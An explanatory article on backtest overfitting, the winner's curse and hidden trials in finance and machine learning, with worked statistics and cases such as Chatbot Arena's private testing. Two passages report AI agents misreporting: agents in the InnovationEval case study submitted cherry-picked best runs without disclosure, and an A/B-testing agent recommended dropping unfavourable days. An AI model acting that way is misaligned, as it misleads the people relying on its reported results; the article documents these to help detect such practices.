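# Backtest overfitting and selective reporting in machine-learning papers: causes, corrections and detection

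## What is backtest overfitting, and what counts as a trial?

Backtest overfitting happens when a researcher tries many versions of a strategy or model on the same data and reports only the best result, so part of the reported performance is luck. The term comes from quantitative finance, where a backtest is a simulation of how a strategy or model would have performed on existing data. A computer can run thousands of backtests quickly. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they repeatedly tune a model on the data meant for evaluating it.

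Suppose a researcher tests a popular trading rule on ten years of daily prices for one share. The rule is to own the share whenever its average price over the last few days is higher than its average over some longer period, and to hold cash otherwise. The rule doesn't specify how many days go into each average, so the researcher tries five short windows and ten long ones, runs all 50 versions on the same ten years, and publishes the best. Every figure in the paper is correct, and the published version would have earned the reported return on those prices. But even if the prices had moved at random and none of the versions had any value, the best of the 50 would probably have looked quite good.

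Investors usually measure a strategy's performance with the Sharpe ratio, which divides its mean excess return (the return above what a safe asset such as a government note pays) by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that earns 6% a year above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) derives an approximation for the highest Sharpe ratio to expect by chance from a set of independent, worthless rules. For the best of 50 such rules over ten years, the approximation gives about 0.7, even though that rule's expected Sharpe ratio afterwards is zero.

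Suppose a team trains a model to recognise bird species in photographs. It divides the photographs into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The model learns its parameters, the internal numbers that turn a picture into an answer, from the training set. The team uses the validation set to choose between configurations and the test set to measure the chosen configuration once, at the end. Before training starts, the team also has to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step shifts the parameters. Another number, the seed, fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the photographs. If the team tries ten learning rates with five seeds each, scores all 50 models on the test set and reports the highest accuracy, it has done the same thing as the share researcher.

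*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a similar real case at Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. It reports that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by roughly 100 points.

In finance, in-sample data are the data a researcher used to choose a strategy, and out-of-sample data are data that played no part in the choice. Bailey and colleagues equate the first with machine learning's training set and the second with its test set, but a test set becomes in-sample once somebody uses it to pick a winner. The validation set is in-sample too, because researchers use it to choose between models, even though no model trained on it. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026)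 applies the point to forecasting models: if researchers use one stretch of history to pick a winner among many architectures and hyperparameter settings, the winner's error on that stretch will look too small.

The inflation of a result is the reported score minus the score the same system would get on fresh data from the same source. If the bird team reports 91.0% and its model would get 90.2% on new photographs collected in the same way, the inflation is 0.8 points. A lower score on photographs from another continent wouldn't measure inflation, because those photographs come from a different source. The paper can include the second number only if the team collected more data, so inflation usually has to be estimated. In a simulation, it can be measured directly because the true performance is known. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated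 a researcher who picks the best of many strategies on pure noise. The winner's in-sample score rose with the number of strategies, while its score on fresh data stayed at the level of a single strategy chosen blindly.

### Where the term came from

Bailey wrote the 2014 paper with the mathematicians Jonathan Borwein and Qiji Jim Zhu and with Marcos López de Prado, who then worked at the investment firm Guggenheim Partners. They gave a new name to a problem that economists already called data snooping. In 2000 Halbert White published a test for it, the Reality Check. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), the test accounts for every strategy the researcher examined, not only the best-performing one.

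In much of their 2014 paper, Bailey and colleagues complain about poor disclosure. They write that the number of configurations tried is "almost never reported", and that nobody can judge how far to trust a backtest without it. If a researcher tries just 45 independent versions of a worthless strategy on five years of data, the best one will show a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. Holding back some data for testing doesn't help much if the test is repeated. *FAQs on backtest overfitting*, a web page the same four wrote for investors, points out that a researcher who repeats a held-out test 20 times, at the usual 95% confidence level, should expect a worthless strategy to pass once.

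They also compared leaving out failed trials to an old swindle. A manager e-mails a market forecast to 102,400 people, telling half of them that prices will rise next month and the other half that prices will fall. The manager then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats this with the rest. After ten months, 100 people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row, and some of them may hand over their savings. They called not reporting the number of trials "a similar kind of fraud".

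The same paper softens that harsh word by adding that most analysts and fund managers probably believe in their backtests. Selective reporting means publishing some trials and leaving out others because of their results, and the arithmetic is the same whether the researcher meant to mislead or forgot about the failures.

The complaint still applies. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 papers on trading systems built around large language models and found that none had corrected its results for the number of configurations tried. They picked the papers by hand, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

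### What counts as a trial

A trial is any configuration that somebody evaluated and whose result could have influenced what the authors reported. The second condition matters more. Xu and colleagues write, "What the researcher may select defines a trial." In their example, four prompts (the written instructions to the language model) and three memory settings give 12 configurations, and running each five times gives 60 runs. A researcher who averages the five runs of each configuration and picks the best average has chosen among 12 results, while one who picks the best single run has chosen among 60, even though both used the same 60 runs.

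Rerunning an unchanged system counts as a trial because scores differ between runs, sometimes by more than the improvement a paper claims. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a standard set of software-repair tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they looked at. Someone who chooses which run to report can therefore show a gain of two or three points without improving the agent.

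Repeated runs also don't correct for choosing a setting based on test-period results. FinMem, one of the trading systems in the review by Xu and colleagues, has a setting for how much risk the agent takes, and its developers chose the value that earned the highest return during the test period. They also reported five repeated runs and a significance test, but these only show how much the chosen system varies from run to run.

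Some trials are easy to overlook. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists several, including switching to a newer model version after seeing the first results and running small pilot experiments that are left out of the paper. Both fit the definition. But a team that decides in advance to test one model on ten datasets, and reports all ten scores, has run one trial with ten measurements.

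Trials can also overlap. A rule that averages prices over 20 days will make nearly the same trades as one that uses 21, so trying both produces little more selection luck than trying one. Statisticians therefore use the effective number of trials, which is the number of independent trials that would produce as much selection luck as the correlated ones the researcher ran. For the 50 share-price rules, it would be well below 50, so the 0.7 above is somewhat too high.

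### What it is not

Ordinary overfitting concerns the parameters of a single model. *FAQs on backtest overfitting* gives an example in which somebody tosses a fair coin ten times, gets five heads followed by five tails, and decides to bet on heads for the first five tosses and tails for the last five. The rule fits the old tosses perfectly, but on the next ten it wins five times and loses five times. Machine-learning researchers keep a test set because fresh data can expose this kind of overfitting. Backtest overfitting can survive that check because the test score itself reflects luck. Each of the 50 trading rules has only two numbers in it, too few to memorise ten years of prices, so the fitting happened when the researcher picked one of the rules.

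Leakage occurs when training includes information the model should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, although images of the same patients appeared in both the training set and the test set. This kind of leakage inflates the score even on the first run, so counting trials will not reveal it. Leakage and backtest overfitting overlap somewhat, since Kapoor and Narayanan also class using the test data to choose a model's input variables as leakage, but the two need different remedies. Xu and colleagues note that choosing a favourable configuration on the test period spoils the final score even if no candidate used information from the future.

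Fabrication is in principle the easiest to tell apart, because the reported accuracy came from no run at all, whereas in selective reporting the number is real. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study called InnovationEval, in which AI agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Checking for invented figures would not have caught this. The paper also studies an intermediate fault, in which an agent reports a real number but attaches it to the wrong experiment. This fault accounted for about four in five unsupported numbers in a hand-checked sample of papers by AI agents.

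### Relatives in other sciences

Psychologists have debated the same problem for longer, and their terms appear in machine-learning papers. The "file drawer" problem is that studies that find nothing go unpublished, so journals report only the successes. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014), in *P-Curve*, compare this with p-hacking, in which a researcher publishes the study but leaves out the analyses that did not reach statistical significance. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that they knew many researchers who did this, including themselves. Machine learning rarely has a significance threshold, but Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, suggest that the wish to beat the best published score plays the same role.

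Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have a multiple-comparisons problem, if different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis. For example, a researcher who looks at the data, sees that a pattern holds only among men, and then tests only men has run one test. A record of trials would not include the tests that other data would have prompted, so even a complete count of trials can understate how easily chance could have produced the result.

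### Two differences between finance and machine learning

There is only one market history, and it is short. A researcher can rerun a trading agent a hundred times, but every run trades through the same crashes and recoveries. Waiting for new data takes years, and by then the market may have changed, partly because other traders have found the same pattern and used it up. When a strategy fails, its inventor can therefore always say that it used to work. (Bailey and colleagues are unmoved by this excuse: in an overfit backtest, they write, the effect was never there.)

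Machine-learning researchers can often draw a new test from the same source. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports doing this with small coding agents. Three modified agents had led the first round of tests. On new tasks their gains were -0.35, -0.39 and +4.10 points, and the developers declined to call even the last one an improvement because it did not hold up statistically across software projects. The supply of new tests can be limited, though, and the developers had nearly used up their pool of checked tasks.

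The other difference is that a published trading strategy is eventually tested in the market, where a false one disappoints the people who paid for it. However, it takes about eight years of live trading to distinguish a true Sharpe ratio of zero from the 0.7 in the backtest with ordinary statistical confidence. Fund companies also tend to close their worst funds, which removes part of the evidence. A machine-learning model that goes into a product is also tested in use, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that engineers often advise a small trial deployment for this reason. They add that the advice does not carry over to science, where the score itself is the evidence for a claim and no product follows. Nobody may ever retest a gain of 0.8 points on a benchmark. Hullman and colleagues point out that even if somebody does and fails to find it, the claim is often impossible to refute, because the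 original paper left out seeds, settings and other sources of variation that could explain the difference.

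## Why does the best of many runs look better than it is?

Every test score is partly luck. Suppose a model would name the bird correctly in 80% of all photographs of a certain kind. On a test of 1,000 such photographs, it will probably get a little more or less than 800 right, perhaps 811 or 792, depending on which photographs are in the test. The score is the model's true accuracy plus an error, and if the team picked the model before seeing any scores, the error averages out to zero over many such tests.

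When a team scores several models and keeps the best, the winner usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its score happened to be large and positive. The winner's error is therefore above zero on average, even though each model's error, taken alone, averages zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

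### How much luck to expect

If 20 configurations each have a true accuracy of 80% and are scored on 1,000 items, the standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The errors closely follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), so the best score exceeds 80% on average by about as much as the largest of 20 draws from that curve exceeds its centre.

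The largest of N independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 equals x if one draw lands on x and the other N − 1 land below it. Any of the N draws can be the largest. To get the expected value of the largest draw, one therefore multiplies x by N, by the height of the curve at x, and by the probability that N − 1 draws all fall below x, then adds up the results over all values of x. No simple formula gives the total for large N, but a computer can calculate it quickly. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the answers for up to 200 draws, and *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives some for larger numbers.

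| Trials (N) | Expected maximum | Shortcut: √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

For the 20 configurations, the expected luck is 1.87 × 1.26, or about 2.4 points. The best of them should score around 82.4%, although none has a true accuracy above 80%. The worst should score around 77.6%, because the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws is twice the expected maximum. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates this gap. A researcher who saw that spread of almost five points could easily conclude that the settings matter a lot.

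Many papers use the shortcut in the last column, √(2 ln N). The probability of a draw above x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and the largest of N draws should lie near the point where this probability is 1/N. Solving for x gives the shortcut. It overshoots because it leaves out smaller terms that still matter at realistic values of N. For 20 trials, it would put the luck at 3.1 points instead of 2.4. DasGupta and colleagues want people to stop using it "unless n is fantastically large", and even for a million draws it gives 5.26 instead of the correct 4.86.

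Bailey and colleagues use a better approximation:

expected maximum ≈ (1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw stays below with probability p, γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577), and e is about 2.718. The formula comes from the theorem that the largest of many normal draws, suitably rescaled, follows a known distribution with mean γ. For ten trials, the formula gives 1.57, close to the correct 1.54. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the number of trials when that number is known, builds on the same formula.

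### When the errors overlap

The 2.4-point figure applies only if the 20 errors are independent. They rarely are, because a team normally scores all its configurations on the same test items. If the test happens to contain many easy photographs, every score goes up, which doesn't help any one configuration to win. Only the part of the error that differs between configurations can affect which one scores highest.

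If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the error variance and the individual part makes up the remaining 1 − ρ. The standard deviation of the individual part is then √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error, and the expected luck shrinks by the same factor, as *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) also derives. With a correlation of 0.75, the factor is one half, so the expected luck in the best of the 20 configurations falls from about 2.4 points to about 1.2.

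Three independent trials would produce slightly less luck than that, and four slightly more, so the effective number of trials is between three and four, although the team ran 20. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* proposes calculating an effective number directly from the correlations, by dividing the square of the number of trials by the sum of the squared entries in their correlation matrix. For the 20 configurations this gives 1.7, which is too low to match the luck. The gap widens in larger searches. With 500 trials at the same correlation, the luck equals that of about ten independent trials, but the formula gives only 1.8. Readers therefore need to know how a paper's "effective number of trials" was calculated before they can interpret it.

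In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe Orcetra, a tool they built that tries many models on a table of data and keeps the best. An early version picked the winner by its test score. From the standard error and about 40 candidates per search, they predicted that the inflation could reach 1.30 accuracy points, but when they logged every candidate's test score, they measured only 0.27. They attributed the difference to overlap, because the candidates shared test rows. The shortcut formula they used for the prediction must have contributed too, since it overshoots by about a quarter at 40 trials.

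Ignoring the overlap between runs can lead to overcorrection. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) simulated a choice among assets with increasingly correlated returns. As the correlation approached 1, the chosen asset's uncorrected Sharpe ratio became accurate, and all the corrected estimates were too low.

Sometimes, though, the bias is larger than the number of trials suggests. Many investment products combine several signals, such as a company's profits and its debts, into one score for picking stocks. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, tested such combinations using random numbers as signals and real US share returns. He found that combining the best k of n signals produces almost as much bias as picking the single best of n^k signals, so combining the best three of 20 is nearly as bad as picking the best of 8,000. Each chosen signal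 contributes its own lucky returns, while the fluctuations around them partly cancel, so the combination looks both profitable and steady. Five worthless signals, each with a return of only one standard error, can combine into a result that passes the usual significance test.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Configurations in a real project differ in quality. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 configurations vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors are again independent with a standard deviation of 1.26 points. The variance of the scores is then 2.6, with 1.0 from true quality and 1.6 from error, and the best score should be 3.01 points above the average. True quality accounts for only 38% of the variance (1.0/2.6), and the same share of the winner's lead is real. On fresh data, the winner should keep 1.16 points of its lead and lose the other 1.85.

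This is regression to the mean. The share of the winner's lead that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the total variance. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will show up in their offspring. Picking the best score is still worthwhile, since the winner is 1.16 points better than a configuration picked at random, but it is a mistake to report the full 3.01. Correlated errors also help here, because luck that the configurations share doesn't count as noise in this calculation. With a correlation of 0.75, the real share of the lead rises from 38% to 71%.

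Hu and Tang tested the equation on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and Hu and Tang scored each one on 600 questions. They then repeatedly split the questions at random, picked the best version on one part (the selection set), and measured how much of its lead remained on the other. Across nine experiments and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the equation's prediction of the remaining share was off by 0.06 on average. With 16 selection questions, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its lead. The equation overestimated this share where a few rewrites had been disastrous. Such rewrites add a lot to the variance of true quality, but they are easy to avoid, and avoiding them does little to identify the best of the remaining versions.

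Even a single trial can produce the winner's curse if the researcher reports it only when it succeeds. Suppose a change makes a system worse by exactly one standard error, and the researcher keeps it only if the new version scores higher than the old one. Most such changes are rejected. According to Hu and Tang, the measurement error for those that are kept averages 1.53 standard errors in their favour, so they appear to improve the system by about half a standard error.

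### More test data and more trials

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, and so does the inflation if the configurations are equally good. On 4,000 items instead of 1,000, the best score of the 20 would be inflated by 1.2 points, even with independent errors. The team would need about 22,000 items to reduce the inflation to half a point.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 public tests of language models. They repeatedly drew a random sample of tasks, picked the model that did best on it, and compared its score on the sample with its score on all the tasks. After scaling the result to the full test, they estimated that the top score was inflated by anywhere from 0.09 points, on a test with 988 tasks, to 3.86 points, on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test with 500 tasks,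 the estimate was 0.90 points. The top score on that test rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.90 points.

Besides the number of tasks, the inflation depends on how close the models are and how much their scores vary. Two of the tests simulate customer service, one for a shop and one for a telephone company, each with 114 tasks and seven models. The inflation was 2.20 points for the shop and 0.18 for the telephone company. In the shop test, five models were too close to separate. In the telephone test, one model was clearly ahead with 98%, so its lead didn't depend on luck, and scores that close to 100% also vary less.

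The luck in the best result grows much more slowly than the number of trials. Going from 20 trials to 500 raises the expected maximum from 1.87 to 3.04, so 25 times as many trials give only 1.6 times as much luck. This is because the tail of the bell curve thins so quickly that each further increase of the same size takes many more trials than the last. Ten independent trials already produce 61% of the luck of a hundred, so the best result can still be substantially inflated when a team has tried only a few variants.

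More data reduced the inflation in complete runs of Hu and Tang's self-rewriting models. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions for choosing between versions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Under the simple formula, 16 times as many questions should cut the inflation to a quarter. The results roughly fit, although the formula covers only a single choice and these runs reused the same questions in every round.

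### How long a backtest has to be

For trading strategies, years of data take the place of test items. Over y years, the standard error of a strategy's average yearly return is the standard deviation of its yearly returns divided by √y. That standard deviation cancels out in the yearly Sharpe ratio, so a worthless strategy's ratio has a standard error of 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years of data. Using hourly prices instead of daily ones doesn't reduce this error, because it depends only on the number of years.

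The best of N independent, worthless strategies should therefore show a Sharpe ratio of M/√y, where M is the expected maximum from the table. Bailey and colleagues turn this around to get what they call the minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best Sharpe ratio of worthless strategies down to some value S, a researcher needs

y = (M / S)² years.

For a Sharpe ratio of 1, this is the square of M, or 2.4 years for 10 trials, 3.5 years for 20 and 6.3 years for 100.

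Their example of 45 trials on five years of data follows from their approximation, which gives M = 2.24 for 45 trials and so M² = 5.0. The exact value of M is 2.21, which would allow 48 trials. The √(2 ln N) shortcut would allow only 12.

They overstate the risk, however, when they write that a researcher who exceeds the limit is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. At 45 trials, the probability that at least one worthless strategy reaches 1 is about 44%. That is still high enough that staying within the limit doesn't offer much protection, and they do call it a necessary condition rather than a sufficient one. A researcher with 45 trials would need more than nine years of data to bring the probability down to 5%.

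Overlap between trials works in the researcher's favour here. Bailey and colleagues also searched through 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the point at which to cut losses and the direction of the bet. The prices were random and covered about four years. If the versions had been independent, the best should have reached a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. It reached 1.27, which is roughly what a hundred independent versions would have produced. (A single random price series gives only a rough figure.)

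The formula also assumes that the researcher stops after N trials, whatever the results. In *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019) instead consider a hypothetical researcher at an investment firm who keeps tweaking a strategy with some real merit until its backtest clears the firm's threshold. They assume that no tweak ever improves future returns, which they admit may sound pessimistic. For strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.3 to 0.5 and a threshold of 0.7, the backtest then looks about twice as good as the strategy's future performance. A longer backtest makes each tweak less likely to succeed, but it doesn't remove the exaggeration, because a researcher who stops only after clearing the threshold will always report at least 0.7.

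### When the winner goes on to lose money

In the cases covered so far, the luck does not carry over to new data. When Bailey and colleagues simulated random walks, those that performed best in the first half of the data had Sharpe ratios of around 1.7 there and around zero in the second half.

They then changed the simulation so that later profits depended on earlier ones. In one version, they shifted every series to have the same average return over the whole period. Because the averages were equal, a strategy that did unusually well in the first half had to do unusually badly in the second, so the best backtests were followed by the worst losses.

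Their other version is more realistic. Accumulated profit drifts back towards a long-run level, covering on average half the remaining distance every 138 observations. Picking the best backtest then means picking the strategy whose profit is furthest above its long-run level, and it should lose about 92% of that excess over the next 500 observations. They suggest that crowding (too many investors making the same trade), economic cycles and bursting bubbles could cause this in real markets.

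From this they conclude that a good backtest predicts losses if nobody has controlled for overfitting. That is true only if profits tend to reverse. If good months tended to follow good months instead, the winning strategy would keep earning for a while. A loss after a good backtest doesn't prove that profits tend to reverse, either. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, picked the best of many calendar rules on 400 days of random prices. That rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 on those days and −1.02 on the next 400. Past price changes had no effect on later ones, so both results were due to luck.

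### Tuning only one side of a comparison

Even a team that uses its test set only once, at the end, can get a comparison with another method wrong.

Suppose the 20 configurations above, whose true accuracies vary by 1 point, belong to the team's new method. An older method, the baseline, has configurations that are just as good and just as varied. The team tries all 20 versions of its own method, picks the best on 1,000 validation items, and runs the baseline once with average settings. As calculated above, the chosen version is truly 1.16 points better than an average one. The test set will show this advantage correctly, and it will hold up on fresh data. But the two methods are equally good, so the team has measured the benefit of trying 20 settings instead of one.

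A larger test set would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain, and a larger validation set would increase the bias. If validation scores had no noise, the team would always find its best configuration, and its advantage over the baseline would grow from 1.16 to 1.87 points. To remove the bias, the team has to tune the baseline as thoroughly as its own method.

Zhang and Zhao's comparison had this problem as well as the one with the test set. They compared Orcetra with two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, and gave all three 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra checked the clock only between candidates, so it typically took 120 seconds, while the others took 70 and 62. It had the best score on 57% of 513 datasets. Zhang and Zhao later repeated the comparison on 143 of these datasets with a proper validation set, an enforced deadline and equal computing power. Orcetra's share of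 wins on those 143 fell from 59% to 34%, and it no longer had a statistically significant lead over either tool.

Picking winners on the test set explained only about 5 of the 25 percentage points of that fall. They attribute most of the rest to unequal computing time. This split is approximate, because they got it by subtraction and the repeat differed from the original in some other ways, but unequal computing time still seems to have contributed more to the fall than picking winners on the test set.

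Orcetra's developers also found a case where the baselines got weaker while Orcetra stayed the same. When they reran 131 of the datasets to test a new feature, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91. But the new feature had not produced the winning model on any of those datasets, and Orcetra's own score was identical on 117. The computer was busier during the rerun, so FLAML and AutoGluon tried fewer candidates in the time they had, while Orcetra just took longer.

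## Which choices in a machine-learning project act as hidden trials?

Orcetra's developers could measure how much luck in selection had raised their best candidate's score because they had logged every candidate's test score. Many projects don't keep such a log, and even a complete list of training runs would miss some trials. Choosing a dataset, a metric or a competing method to compare against is also a trial if someone sees the result and can still change the choice.

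A reported score can mislead because of contamination, cherry-picking or misreporting. Contamination, also called leakage, can happen in a language model when its training text includes web pages with the test questions and answers. Cherry-picking means choosing among runs, settings or competitors after seeing the results. Misreporting means giving a wrong or incomplete account of the system or its scores. Hidden trials are a form of cherry-picking, and leaving them out of the paper is misreporting.

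In a typical project, researchers have to choose at least nine things: the datasets, how to split them, the architecture, the hyperparameters, the seed, when to stop training, the prompt, the metric and the baseline. If each choice has only two acceptable options, there are 2⁹ (512) possible versions of the paper, and with three options each there are 3⁹ (19,683).

A team is unlikely to run all 512 combinations. More often, it settles one choice at a time and keeps whichever option scores better, which takes ten runs. If the ten scores have independent errors, luck inflates the final score by an expected 1.54 standard errors, about half the figure for 500 independent runs. If each of the nine choices instead adds its own independent share of luck to the score, the team keeps the luckier option nine times, and the expected inflation is slightly higher, at 1.69 standard errors. The paper may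 then show a single run and mention "preliminary experiments".

### From the dataset to the stopping point

Suppose a team tries its forecasting method on ten public datasets and has room for four in the paper. There are 210 ways to pick four from ten, and the team already knows which four look best. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) found that a suitable choice of four datasets could make 46% of the methods it compared look like the best, and 77% look like one of the best three.

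Reporting only the four datasets on which a method won, and omitting the six on which it lost, can mislead even if none of the scores was lucky. The method may do just as well on fresh data from each of the four sources, in which case the reported scores are not inflated. It would still be wrong to claim that the method is better in general, because it lost on most of the datasets tested.

The next choice is which part of the data to test on. A different random split puts different photographs in the test set, so a team that splits the data five times and reports the best result has run five trials. With data collected over time, the team chooses which dates to include. In an A/B test, for example, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that experimenters asked an AI agent whether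 the new version had a statistically significant effect in any seven-day period, and that in a number of sessions the agent itself recommended removing days with unfavourable readings. A four-week test contains 22 seven-day periods, and the agent can check them all with hardly any effort from the person asking.

An architecture is the arrangement of a model's internal parts. A team that tries every combination of four architectures, five learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of examples the model sees in each training step) has 60 configurations. The paper will usually describe the winning architecture and list its settings, but readers can't tell whether the learning rate was the first value the team tried or the fifth. Comparing the 60 configurations on the validation set doesn't bias the final test score. They become hidden trials when the team looks at the test score and then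 changes something, as FinMem's developers did with their risk setting.

A team can also inherit trials from an earlier paper. If it copies settings that other researchers tuned on the same test set, it benefits from their luck without running any extra models.

David Picard studied the choice of random seed in a 2021 paper, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*. Picard trained the same small model with up to 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Most seeds gave similar accuracies, but the best and the worst were nearly two percentage points apart. A standard deviation of a quarter of a point is enough to produce that gap, because the best of 10,000 normally distributed results should lie 3.85 standard deviations above the average and the worst equally far below it. Picking the best of only ten seeds should still give 40% of the gain over the average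 that picking the best of 10,000 would give.

Choosing when to stop training can also involve hidden trials. Most teams save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it trains, and the score varies slightly between them. A team that scores 20 checkpoints on the test set and reports the best has run 20 trials within a single training run, although these trials are strongly correlated because neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes.

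In an A/B test, the equivalent is checking the result repeatedly and stopping when it looks good. If the two versions are equally good and an analyst checks for significance at five evenly spaced times, stopping at the first significant result, the probability of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. The A/B testing agent's team now audits finished sessions for this kind of stopping and for searches across time windows and metrics.

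### Prompts, metrics and baselines

Prompts are especially easy to vary. Many researchers now use language models to label data, such as marking which of 10,000 online comments are hostile, and then run a statistical test on the labels. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) warn in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a researcher can keep changing the prompt, the output format or the decoding parameters, which control how the model picks its words, until the test gives the desired result. Three wordings, two output formats and three decoding settings make 18 trials, and the researcher may report only the prompt that worked.

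Once the models have run, trying another metric takes only a line of code. Suppose a company compares two identical versions of its website on 20 independent metrics. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the probability that at least one metric shows a significant difference is 64%. The probability would be lower with real metrics because they overlap. For example, people who spend longer on a site also tend to buy more. A machine-learning team can likewise choose to report accuracy, the share of rare cases found, or some average of the two.

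The last choice is the baseline, the existing method against which a new model is compared. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and claimed to beat standard numerical methods. They judged the baseline to be weak in 60 of them. Some papers compared a fast but rough model with a conventional solver set to much higher accuracy, although a conventional solver at the model's accuracy would also have been fast. Others used an outdated or inefficient solver.

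We can't infer from this count how many of the 60 teams ran a hidden trial, because a paper can look the same whether its team tried a strong baseline, lost to it and switched to a weaker one, or never thought of the strong baseline at all. Only the first case involves a hidden trial, but both mislead readers.

### Twenty-seven private models on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two chatbots' scores determines how often one beats the other. A chatbot that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the votes.

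Several of the people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. In November 2024 they asked the operators why one of those models appeared in so few comparisons, and during these discussions they learned of the private testing. They then collected votes from January to March 2025 and tried to identify who had made the anonymous models. They attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Variants on a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from universities.

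Meta's entry had caused a dispute before the paper came out. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters and should have made this clearer. The operators added the publicly downloadable version to the site and promised to update their policies.

The benefit of 27 attempts is harder to establish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* contradicts its own figure of 100 points for ten variants, because its main text puts the simulated gain at about 50 points for 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators rejected the larger figure and wrote that the numbers in the original plot were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve without simulating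 any votes, so the gain depended entirely on the assumed width of that curve. In another simulation reported in the note, the differences between the scores of 50 identical submissions were negligible.

The 50-point figure probably comes from a corrected version, because the main text describes a simulation that generates votes and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. The two simulations still measure different effects. Any gain from identical submissions is luck, but the paper's variants differ in true strength, so part of their gain is real. Both the lucky and the real part give the company an advantage over a competitor that may submit only one model.

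The Cohere team also tried the method on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of their Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the operators that the two were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

Chance alone would produce a gap of about that size. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points at the 95% level, or a standard error of about 11, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. Reporting the better of two scores would add six points on average, and reporting the best of 27 would add a little over 20. This gain shrinks as each model collects more votes, which may be why the operators' side found so little of it.

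The team's other live test used two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Nine models ranked between them, but some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

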